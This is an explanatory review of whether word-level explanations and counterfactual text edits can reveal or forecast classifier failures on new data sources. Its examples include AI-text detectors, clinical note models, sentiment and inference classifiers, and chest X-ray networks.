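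The explanations would not have led a developer to predict correctly which detectors would transfer better. The paragraph count would probably have raised suspicion. Half of the AI-written texts that the COLING random forest caught had just one paragraph, while the human texts it recognised had a median of 17. An essay pasted into a web form may lose its paragraph breaks, which would make it look more like AI writing to the detector. Part-of-speech diversity sounds much more like a real property of style. A developer judging by these impressions would have expected the PAN detectors to transfer better, but they were the ones whose scores collapsed. The comparison isn't fair, however, because the COLING detectors were poor to begin with.

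A developer could not have used the small overlap between the rankings as a warning either. Comparing the rankings requires a second detector trained on labelled texts from the second source, and a developer who has those texts can measure the first detector's accuracy on them directly.

The published averages for part-of-speech diversity are 2.3 for human texts in PAN and 12.0 for those in COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues define this measure as an entropy, and a value of 12 bits would require about 4,000 equally common parts of speech, so the program must have calculated the two figures differently. If the cross-benchmark tests used these values, the PAN detectors received numbers about five times as large as those they were trained on, which may also explain part of their drop in performance. Explanations of PAN texts could not have revealed this discrepancy.

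Word-level explanations would have been less informative about these detectors, because the number of paragraphs isn't a property of any single word. But a high score on one benchmark doesn't show that a feature, whether a word or a measurement, separates human from AI writing elsewhere.

### Detectors that read the words

Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, scored individual words. They trained detectors on two collections. HC3 PLUS contains human and ChatGPT answers to questions, along with paraphrases, summaries and translations. The other, artem9k, is more varied and contains human text from Reddit and the web and AI text from four models.

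The test used headlines from the news site HuffPost. Three open models (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma) each wrote an article for every headline, with instructions to write like a reporter for a neighbourhood app and to avoid typical AI words such as "delve". The test set contained 3,597 of these articles and the 1,199 human articles originally published under the same headlines, all cut to about 150 words.

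| Detector | Training data | AI articles caught | Human articles flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | HC3 PLUS | 46.0% | 0.08% | 0.896 |
| RoBERTa | HC3 PLUS | almost 100% | 43.37% | 0.806 |
| RoBERTa | artem9k | 48.0% | 0.08% | 0.995 |

AUROC is the chance that a random AI article gets a higher AI score than a random human one. The third detector's AUROC was 0.995, so it ranked the articles almost perfectly. It missed half of the AI articles mainly because their scores, though higher than those of human articles, fell below the standard cut-off of 0.5. A different cut-off would have greatly changed the result, as with DistilBERT on ISOT's new topics.

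Morloher and colleagues describe three kinds of cue:

- **Calls to action.** In AI articles that the third detector caught, words such as "If", "interested" and "questions" had the highest scores. They come from sentences like "If you are interested, please reach out", which chatbots tend to add.
- **Specific names.** A made-up report of a trial fooled both DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Names such as "Mesa County Courthouse" and "Judge Rosemary Barkett" pushed the output towards "human".
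- **Formal prose.** In a human-written encyclopedia entry that the third detector flagged, "John", "original" and "an" counted towards "AI". Morloher and colleagues suggest that it treats a formal, factual style as a sign of machine writing.

The evidence for each of these is thin. The overall word profile comes from 50 correctly classified AI articles. Reporters for a neighbourhood app often tell readers whom to contact, so the calls to action may reflect the instructions as much as chatbots' habits. The finding about names comes from a handful of articles chosen because they had fooled a detector. In the encyclopedia entry, all three words have the same score, 0.0149. The version of SHAP used scores stretches of text and can divide a stretch's score equally among its words, so "an" may have had no effect by itself.

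The idea about formal prose came from a second test, with 2,000 human-written introductions to Wikipedia articles and 2,000 by an older model, GPT-3 Curie. The third detector caught 87% of the AI texts and flagged 16.95% of the human ones, compared with 0.08% of the human news articles. Morloher and colleagues acknowledge that both the kind of text and the model that wrote the AI versions had changed, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The change of model cannot explain the false alarms, though, because those involve only human texts. Something about Wikipedia's writing must have caused them, possibly its formality, but Wikipedia introductions also differ from HuffPost articles in subject and layout. Morloher and colleagues did not measure formality or compare the 339 flagged introductions with the other 1,661.

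A reader who had seen the words "interested" and "questions" beforehand might well have predicted that the third detector would miss AI articles without a call to action. This prediction would have been partly right, because the detector did miss half of the articles, but wrong about the reason. The detector ranks articles almost perfectly, so it must also be picking up something in the articles it misses.

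The failures of the detectors trained on HC3 PLUS would have been harder to predict. Both detectors learned from the same texts, but one missed AI-written articles and the other flagged human-written ones as AI. Morloher and colleagues attribute the first failure to the question-and-answer style of the training data and the second to overfitting. Both explanations are plausible in hindsight, but someone who knew only that the detectors had learned from questions and answers would have had no reason to expect one kind of failure from DistilBERT and the other from RoBERTa.

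### Explaining a failure and forecasting one

In both studies, the researchers measured a failure first and explained it afterwards. This is much easier than forecasting the failure, because the explanation only has to fit a known result, while a test can prove a forecast wrong. If the PAN detectors had done well on COLING, part-of-speech diversity could have explained that too, as a stable difference between human and machine style.

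Pudasaini and colleagues recommend testing detectors on new data and use explanations to find out what went wrong, without claiming that explanations can replace the tests. A developer can't tell what to repair from an F1 of 0.67 alone, but if the explanations give the paragraph count a high score, the developer could remove that measurement or standardise the layout of texts. The researchers also noticed that many errors involved very short texts, and recommend a minimum length. Morloher and colleagues similarly argue that developers can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether a detector has learned real signs of AI writing or superficial patterns in its training data.

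This is a sensible use of explanations because it assumes only that odd explanations can expose a bad model, but the diagnoses still need checking. For example, the human texts that the COLING random forest wrongly flagged had a median length of 171 words, against 212 for those it recognised. The means are much further apart, at 221 and 421 words, but a few very long texts account for much of that difference, so comparing means overstates the role of length. A minimum length would help with texts of 20 or 30 words but would not prevent most of the false alarms.

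In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) tested whether explanations help people predict a detector's decisions. Their 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, first looked at a detector's decisions on one set of texts and guessed its decisions on a second set. They then saw explanations for the first set and guessed again on the second. The study used three detectors and three explanation methods, including Anchor, which gives rules such as "if the text contains this word, the detector will usually answer AI".

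| Explanation | Correct guesses before | Correct guesses after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% |

Only the fall with LIME was statistically significant, yet participants rated LIME the most useful of the three. LIME's inaccurate explanations may have misled them. In a separate test, the researchers mixed sentences from human and AI texts and checked whether the top-scoring word came from the type of text the detector had named. LIME's top word did 54.6% of the time, no better than random scores (56.5%), while SHAP's did 69.2% of the time.

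All the texts in this study came from one collection. If explanations don't help people predict a detector's decisions on familiar kinds of text, they probably won't help people predict its errors on unfamiliar kinds. This applies mainly to tasks like this one, where people have few ideas of their own about which words matter.

### Sensible words in clinical notes

Doctors and nurses know much more about the words in medical records than most people know about the marks of AI writing. In *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019) used notes from two Dutch psychiatric institutions, in Utrecht and the Rotterdam area, to predict which patients would become violent or threatening in the first four weeks of a stay. Before training any model, they listed the words most closely associated with violence at each site. Many were unsurprising,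 such as "aggressive", "angry" and "threatening". The words were also stable within each site. Each of the top 20 remained among the strongest tenth of terms in at least 95% of resamples of the notes.

Both models performed worse at the other site. The Utrecht model's AUROC fell from 0.797 in Utrecht to 0.643 in Rotterdam, where a locally trained model reached 0.764. The Utrecht model identified only 13.4% of the Rotterdam admissions that led to violence, compared with 33.6% for the local model. The Rotterdam model's AUROC fell less, to 0.722 in Utrecht.

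This is the closest of these cases to a check made before an external test, but it isn't quite one, because the words describe the notes. Menger and colleagues warn that they do not directly explain the model, which converted each patient's notes into a list of numbers before making a prediction. The study shows that a developer can find a sensible and stable set of words in the data and train a model on those data, and the model can still lose much of its accuracy at another hospital. The loss occurred despite some agreement between the sites on which words matter, since "aggressive" was on both lists.

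Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease*, checked plausibility more formally. Their classifier detects reasons for giving patients a drug that protects the stomach. They compared its ten highest-scoring words with the 14 reasons in a Chinese guideline. Two, "anticoagulation" and "trauma", matched directly, and seven matched indirectly. They marked the last, "meniscus injury", as a possible artefact. The data came from 66 patients at one hospital, with only ten in the test set, so a knee injury could easily have become a cue because one or two patients had it. The list suggests that the classifier uses mostly sound medical reasons, and notes from a second hospital could test this prediction.

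Word scores have been more clearly useful for finding information leaks. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) describes a model that predicts hospital discharge from clinical notes. Selecting notes by their time stamps was meant to exclude future information, but word scores showed that the model still relied on discharge-related phrases. Staff may write such phrases because they have already decided to send the patient home. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, used SHAP during training to limit this reliance. Their preliminary results suggest that the predicted probabilities became more accurate, although the model did not consistently get better at telling the two groups of patients apart.

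### Warnings from unlabelled posts

A developer can also compare a classifier's top words on the old source with its top words on the new one. This requires no labels, so in principle it could forecast performance on the new source. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (Pall and Yadav, 2026) makes this comparison for four models that sort posts into "normal", "depression", "anxiety" and "stress". AUROC was about 0.98 on held-out posts. Excluding one model that had already learned from the full collection behind the Reddit test, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit and to about 0.60 on Twitter. The 0.69 may be too high, because that model's earlier training data partly overlapped with the same collection. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and class, the lists of the ten most important words on different platforms had no words in common.

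This result is hard to interpret. The training posts averaged 118 words and the new ones fewer than 20, and people write about different things on different platforms, so the top words might differ completely even for a classifier that worked well on both. Some of the apparent errors may come from the new labels, which Pall and Yadav converted from emotion labels, for instance by counting anger as stress. Since nearly every comparison gave zero, a developer also couldn't have used the measure to predict which model's performance would drop the most. Further training on 625 labelled Reddit comments or 286 tweets was more useful, raising AUROC by an average of 0.216.

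Reports of failure on new sources need as much scrutiny as word-level explanations do. In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026), a classifier that used only the text of news articles had an F1 of 0.885 and an accuracy of 79.45% on a random split, but an F1 of zero and an accuracy of 20.54% on a split by source. The two accuracies add up to almost exactly 100%, and a classifier would get these scores if it labelled every article propaganda in the first test and every article reliable in the second. The classifier had probably never learned to tell the two apart, so word scores could not have predicted the loss of that ability on new sources.

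### A forecast with chest X-rays

The clearest test of whether explanations can forecast errors comes from medical images. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them on X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi. They specified their hypotheses in advance. One was that a network's positive findings would more often be correct if its highlights were concentrated on the chest, where a doctor would expect them. Another was that combining this measure with the network's confidence would make errors at the new hospitals easier to detect.

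For one network, a DenseNet, the probability that a correct finding had more concentrated highlights than a wrong one was 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. Guessing would give 0.5. The corresponding probabilities for confidence were 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. For the other network, the probability for concentration was close to 0.5 at every site. Adding concentration to confidence never improved the detection of errors by more than about 0.01, even at the upper end of the margin of error.

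Adding highlight concentration made error detection worse for the DenseNet in Hanoi. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated highlights were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the combined score treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, findings with concentrated highlights were more likely to be correct, so the score adjusted for concentration in the wrong direction.

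The study predicted errors on individual images, whereas a developer validating a text classifier wants to predict its overall accuracy. A measure that fails at one task might still work for the other. But unlike the detector studies, this study tested a prediction that its results could contradict. It also shows how much each signal would have helped a user. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated highlights reduced this to 50.3%, and keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced it to 42.1%.

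## Experiments that edit the text to test a suspected cue

A developer who finds an odd word near the top of an explanation can test whether the classifier depends on it by changing the word while keeping the text's meaning, then running the classifier again. If the word should not affect the label, the prediction should stay the same. Researchers call such a change a counterfactual edit. Unlike LIME's random deletions, a counterfactual edit targets one cue and should produce a text that someone could have written.

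*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reviewer who calls Spielberg "a great spinner of a yarn" but was disappointed this time. A classifier labels the review favourable because his name often appears in favourable training reviews. To check this, a developer could make the edits below. The probabilities are invented.

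| Version of the review | Probability of "favourable" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | |
| Another director's name instead of "Spielberg" | 0.35 | −0.45 |
| "Story" instead of "yarn" | 0.78 | −0.02 |

The last row is a control, because any rewording can change the output a little. Subtracting the control's shift leaves a shift of about 0.43 due to the name in this review. The new name may have associations of its own, so the developer should try several names, repeat the test on many reviews and average the results.

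### Finding suspects by comparing two sources

Wang and colleagues automated both the search for suspicious words and the test. Their method has three steps:

1. It runs one BERT classifier on two collections, such as film and restaurant reviews, and uses attention scores to rank the words in each by importance.
2. It looks for words that are important in only one collection. "Terrible" should matter in both, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews.
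3. It replaces each suspect with synonyms and measures accuracy again. This step is needed because "delicious" also matters in only one collection, although it is a good reason for a favourable label. If accuracy hardly changes, the method clears the word.

In one review, a customer complained that a product had failed to keep bread fresh. Changing one "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive. (The edit also made the sentence ungrammatical, which may have contributed.)

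Three crowd workers then judged whether each suspected shortcut determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. The table shows how many of the top 50 words they considered shortcuts after each step.

| Collection | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The synonym test helped most with film-review sentences, but even there the workers accepted two-thirds of the final suspects as real signs of sentiment.

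The kitchen reviews show why odd words alone are a poor reason to reject a classifier. Most of the 50 most important words for a classifier trained on these reviews were things like "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart". The same classifier labelled 98.2% of electronics reviews correctly, but only 71.5% of film-review sentences. When Wang and colleagues hid the confirmed shortcuts during training, accuracy rose to 98.6% and 72.8% respectively, so these shortcuts explain little of the loss on film reviews. Attention scores may also have exaggerated their influence.

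Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, object that comparing collections works only if one of them lacks the cue. They argue this is rarely true of cues that come from shared annotation practices. For example, crowd workers wrote sentence pairs for SNLI and MultiNLI in much the same way, and could easily have used "never" to create contradictions in both. In the comparison, "never" would then look like a genuine sign of contradiction.

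### From a pattern in the data to dependence in a model

UNMASK is a program that looks for cues without using word-level explanations or a second collection. For sentence pairs from MultiNLI, it worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a large language model, read batches of training pairs without their labels and proposed 625 surface patterns. It wrote each as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair.
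2. The program removed duplicates and repaired or discarded faulty code, which left 172 patterns.
3. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data measured how strongly each pattern went with a label. The program kept the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.
4. The program looked at pairs that had the pattern but a different label, and checked whether the classifier chose the pattern's label unusually often. All ten patterns passed.
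5. GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label without being told the intended answer.
6. The program compared the classifier's outputs before and after each edit.

The third step uses the odds ratio to measure the strength of an association:

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{P(y\mid b)\,/\,(1-P(y\mid b))}{P(y\mid \text{not }b)\,/\,(1-P(y\mid \text{not }b))}$$

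Here *b* means that the pattern is present and *y* is the label. Of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence, 53% were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others, which gives an odds ratio of 2.86. This describes the data and would be the same if nobody had trained a classifier. The last step measures the classifier's dependence on the pattern:

$$\overline{\Delta p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(p(y\mid x_j^{\text{edited}})-p(y\mid x_j)\bigr)$$

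Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as confirmed if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than three points on average and the drop was statistically significant. They confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average change for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
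|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

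The fourth pattern shows most clearly that a model may not use a correlation in its training data. Both models were trained on the same pairs and tested with the same edits, but only BERT's output changed detectably. A developer who looked only at word counts would have suspected both models equally. However, negation did affect RoBERTa, whose output changed with the broader pattern in the third row.

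BERT may well use the last pattern, which has the strongest association with a label. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee reliance, but they had only 27 edited pairs, and BERT's output changed about as much on average as it did for negation words. They calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

Some of the confirmed effects could come from edits that changed the correct label. A reviewer checked 50 edited sentence pairs and found five that no longer clearly fit their original label, usually because the new wording was weaker, such as "rarely" for "never". When an edit removes a contradiction, a good classifier should lower its probability of contradiction. If one edit in ten removed the contradiction completely, a perfect classifier's probability would fall by up to ten percentage points on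 average, which is similar to many of the effects measured for BERT. The five cases were borderline, so the real distortion is probably smaller. RoBERTa also did not respond to some patterns, which suggests that those edits mostly preserved the label.

An edit can also leave the cue in place in different words. In one pair, the first sentence says that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the second denies it because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o's version of the second sentence uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The program counted the negation pattern as removed because "cannot" was not on its list of negation words. If BERT reacts to "cannot" as it does to "no", testing it with this edit will make it seem less dependent on negation than it is.

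### Film reviews in which the edits confirmed nothing

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on film-review sentences and full IMDB reviews with BERT. The strongest patterns were sentiment words such as "terrible" and "superb", with average odds ratios of about five. Five patterns in the sentences and eight in the full reviews occurred in enough texts to test. The tests confirmed none of them, and the average change in probability was less than one point.

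Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since the task measures sentiment words. The test shows only that BERT did not depend on the particular words on the list, not that it ignores sentiment words. Each edit had to keep the review's sentiment, so other words still had to convey a reviewer's contempt, and BERT evidently detected it from those.

It also doesn't show that the classifier was free of shortcuts. None of the ten patterns selected for the full reviews involved a rating such as "3 out of 10", a cue that BERT is known to learn from IMDB. A developer who took "none confirmed" to mean that the classifier had no shortcuts could have missed its reliance on ratings.

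### Retraining on the confirmed patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to retrain the classifiers. They grouped the training examples by label and by whether each pattern was present, then took equal numbers from each group so that the pattern no longer predicted the label. They compared several ways of using these groups. The one that worked best on HANS added a small model whose only input was the patterns, which left the main model to learn what the patterns could not predict.

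This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4%, which is close to guessing, to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. On the pairs that break the shared-words rule, BERT's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5% for one type of sentence but only from 1.4% to 19.3% for another, so it still depended on shared words much of the time.

On SNLI, which was not built to expose this cue, BERT's accuracy was 80.1% before the repair and 80.0% after it. Ravuru and Srivastava had confirmed that BERT depended on the cue and had reduced that dependence, but the repair helped only where the cue gave wrong answers. We would expect this if SNLI shares MultiNLI's cues.

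They also tested the method on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight demographic groups, and reported the lowest of the 16 figures. Retraining only the classifier's final layer raised this worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier reached 70.1% using groups labelled by hand. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

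All ten patterns in that experiment passed the main editing test for both models. Most involved the names of groups, which hate-speech classifiers also tend to overuse. But the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", whose removal lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults are a good reason to call a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide whether a classifier should depend on the cues that the edits reveal.

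### Keeping a phrase and changing the text around it

In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) find phrases that often occur in texts to which a classifier gives the same label. They then insert each phrase into other texts on which the classifier is otherwise almost undecided. If the average probability of the phrase's label in these texts is above 0.7, they treat the phrase as a cause of the prediction. For example, "because he's" pushed BERT towards calling a film review unfavourable.

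On film-review sentences, 67 phrases were strongly associated with BERT's predictions, but only 17 passed this test. Again, most of the correlations did not reflect dependence, even though this time the researchers had measured them on the model's own predictions. On full film reviews, however, 154 of 228 phrases passed.

Many of the new texts are gibberish, such as "i was supposed to be when or how this movie", so some of the results may reflect how the classifier handles broken sentences. Zhang and colleagues also asked four machine learning developers which phrases were wrong reasons for a label. The developers agreed completely about the phrases from one question-answering dataset, but no better than chance about those from an LSTM trained on film-review sentences. One of the LSTM's phrases was "n't" as a sign of an unfavourable review, which could be a sensible use of negation or a crude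 shortcut.

### Reviews rewritten to reverse the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers rewrite about 2,400 IMDB reviews to reverse the sentiment with as few changes as possible, so that the prediction ought to change. The workers turned "captivating" into "mind numbing", for instance, or three stars into eight. Each rewrite took roughly five minutes.

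Testing on the rewritten reviews revealed faults that testing on held-out originals had missed. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly labelled 80.0% of held-out originals but only 51.0% of their rewritten versions. Its strongest features included "romantic" for favourable reviews and "horror" for unfavourable ones, words that the workers had no reason to change. BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%.

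Kaushik and colleagues also used the rewritten reviews for training. When a review and its rewrite with the opposite label both contain "horror", the word no longer predicts the label. The table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on a mix of originals and rewrites that also totals 3,400. The linear classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), and all figures are accuracy in per cent.

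| Classifier and training data | Held-out originals | Held-out rewrites | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, originals only | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| SVM, originals and rewrites | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, originals and rewrites | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

A developer choosing by accuracy on held-out originals would have picked the version that did worse on all three new sources. The better version was more accurate on the rewrites both times, though it had the advantage of having trained on similar rewrites. Three other types of classifier also did better on the new sources after training on both kinds of review, except that one did not improve on Amazon.

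A follow-up paper, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), tests words picked out by an automatic explanation tool. Replacing all of these words with noise lowered an SVM's accuracy from 87.8% to 83.6% on held-out reviews and from 79.9% to 75.9% on Yelp. The words evidently carried information that was useful on both sources. But the losses were about equal, so there is no sign that the tool favoured words that transfer well.

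Training on edited texts has worked less well for sentence pairs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares RoBERTa trained on 8,300 original and edited pairs from Kaushik and colleagues with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Training with the edits did not improve accuracy on MultiNLI, and it lowered accuracy on examples with misleading negation. The set with edits was also less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues still recommend edited texts for testing models.

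Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found similar results on MultiNLI, where RoBERTa reached 70.0% when trained on edited pairs and 73.8% when trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. They attribute the gap to the words that the edits leave unchanged. For example, if the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, an annotator might create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second. The word "two" then appears with both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore it, just as it learns to ignore "horror" in film reviews. But changing "two" to "three" would also have created a contradiction, and the classifier may now miss contradictions of that kind.

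Joshi and He proved that this can happen in a linear model in which each feature equals the label times a fixed mean, plus noise. An edit moves some of the genuine features to the values typical of the opposite label. The genuine features it leaves alone lose their correlation with the label and get a weight of zero, exactly like spurious ones. With equal noise in all features, and genuine and spurious features of equal total strength, edited data give a worse model than ordinary data if

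$$\lVert\mu_{\text{edited}}\rVert^2<\frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6}\approx0.77,$$

where the squared means of all the genuine features add up to 1. Edits therefore have to cover most of the genuine signal before they help.

Their experiments fit this account. RoBERTa models trained only on edits that inserted words correctly classified 55.0% of the pairs that annotators had edited by changing a negation, while models trained on ordinary pairs correctly classified 69.3%. The annotators also introduced a cue of their own by using negation to create contradictions even more often than in the original data.

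More varied edits may avoid some of these problems. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger changes to reviews. In some settings, training on these edited reviews improved sentiment classification more than training on the hand-made edits, both on held-out data and on data from new sources.

### Classifiers that pass the test

A developer can only edit a cue that somebody has thought of. GPT-4o can suggest many more patterns than a person would, but UNMASK requires each one to be a line of code, which excludes topic, tone and most kinds of style.

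A classifier can also pass every edit test and still fail on a new source. In a car review, changing "unpredictable" to "erratic" keeps the meaning, and a good car-review classifier will keep its prediction. The same classifier may still fail on film reviews, where "unpredictable" is often praise. The edit doesn't reveal this problem because it tests for reliance on irrelevant words, and the classifier doesn't rely on any.

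Edits can at least put an upper limit on the errors that one known cue could cause. A developer who is confident that the edits preserve the meaning doesn't need labels, and so can run them on texts from the new source. Suppose a publisher's tag occurs in 20% of those texts, and removing it reverses the prediction for 30% of the texts that contain it. Removing the tag then changes 6% of all predictions, so the tag can cause errors on at most 6% of texts. The classifier may still get many of the others wrong for different reasons.
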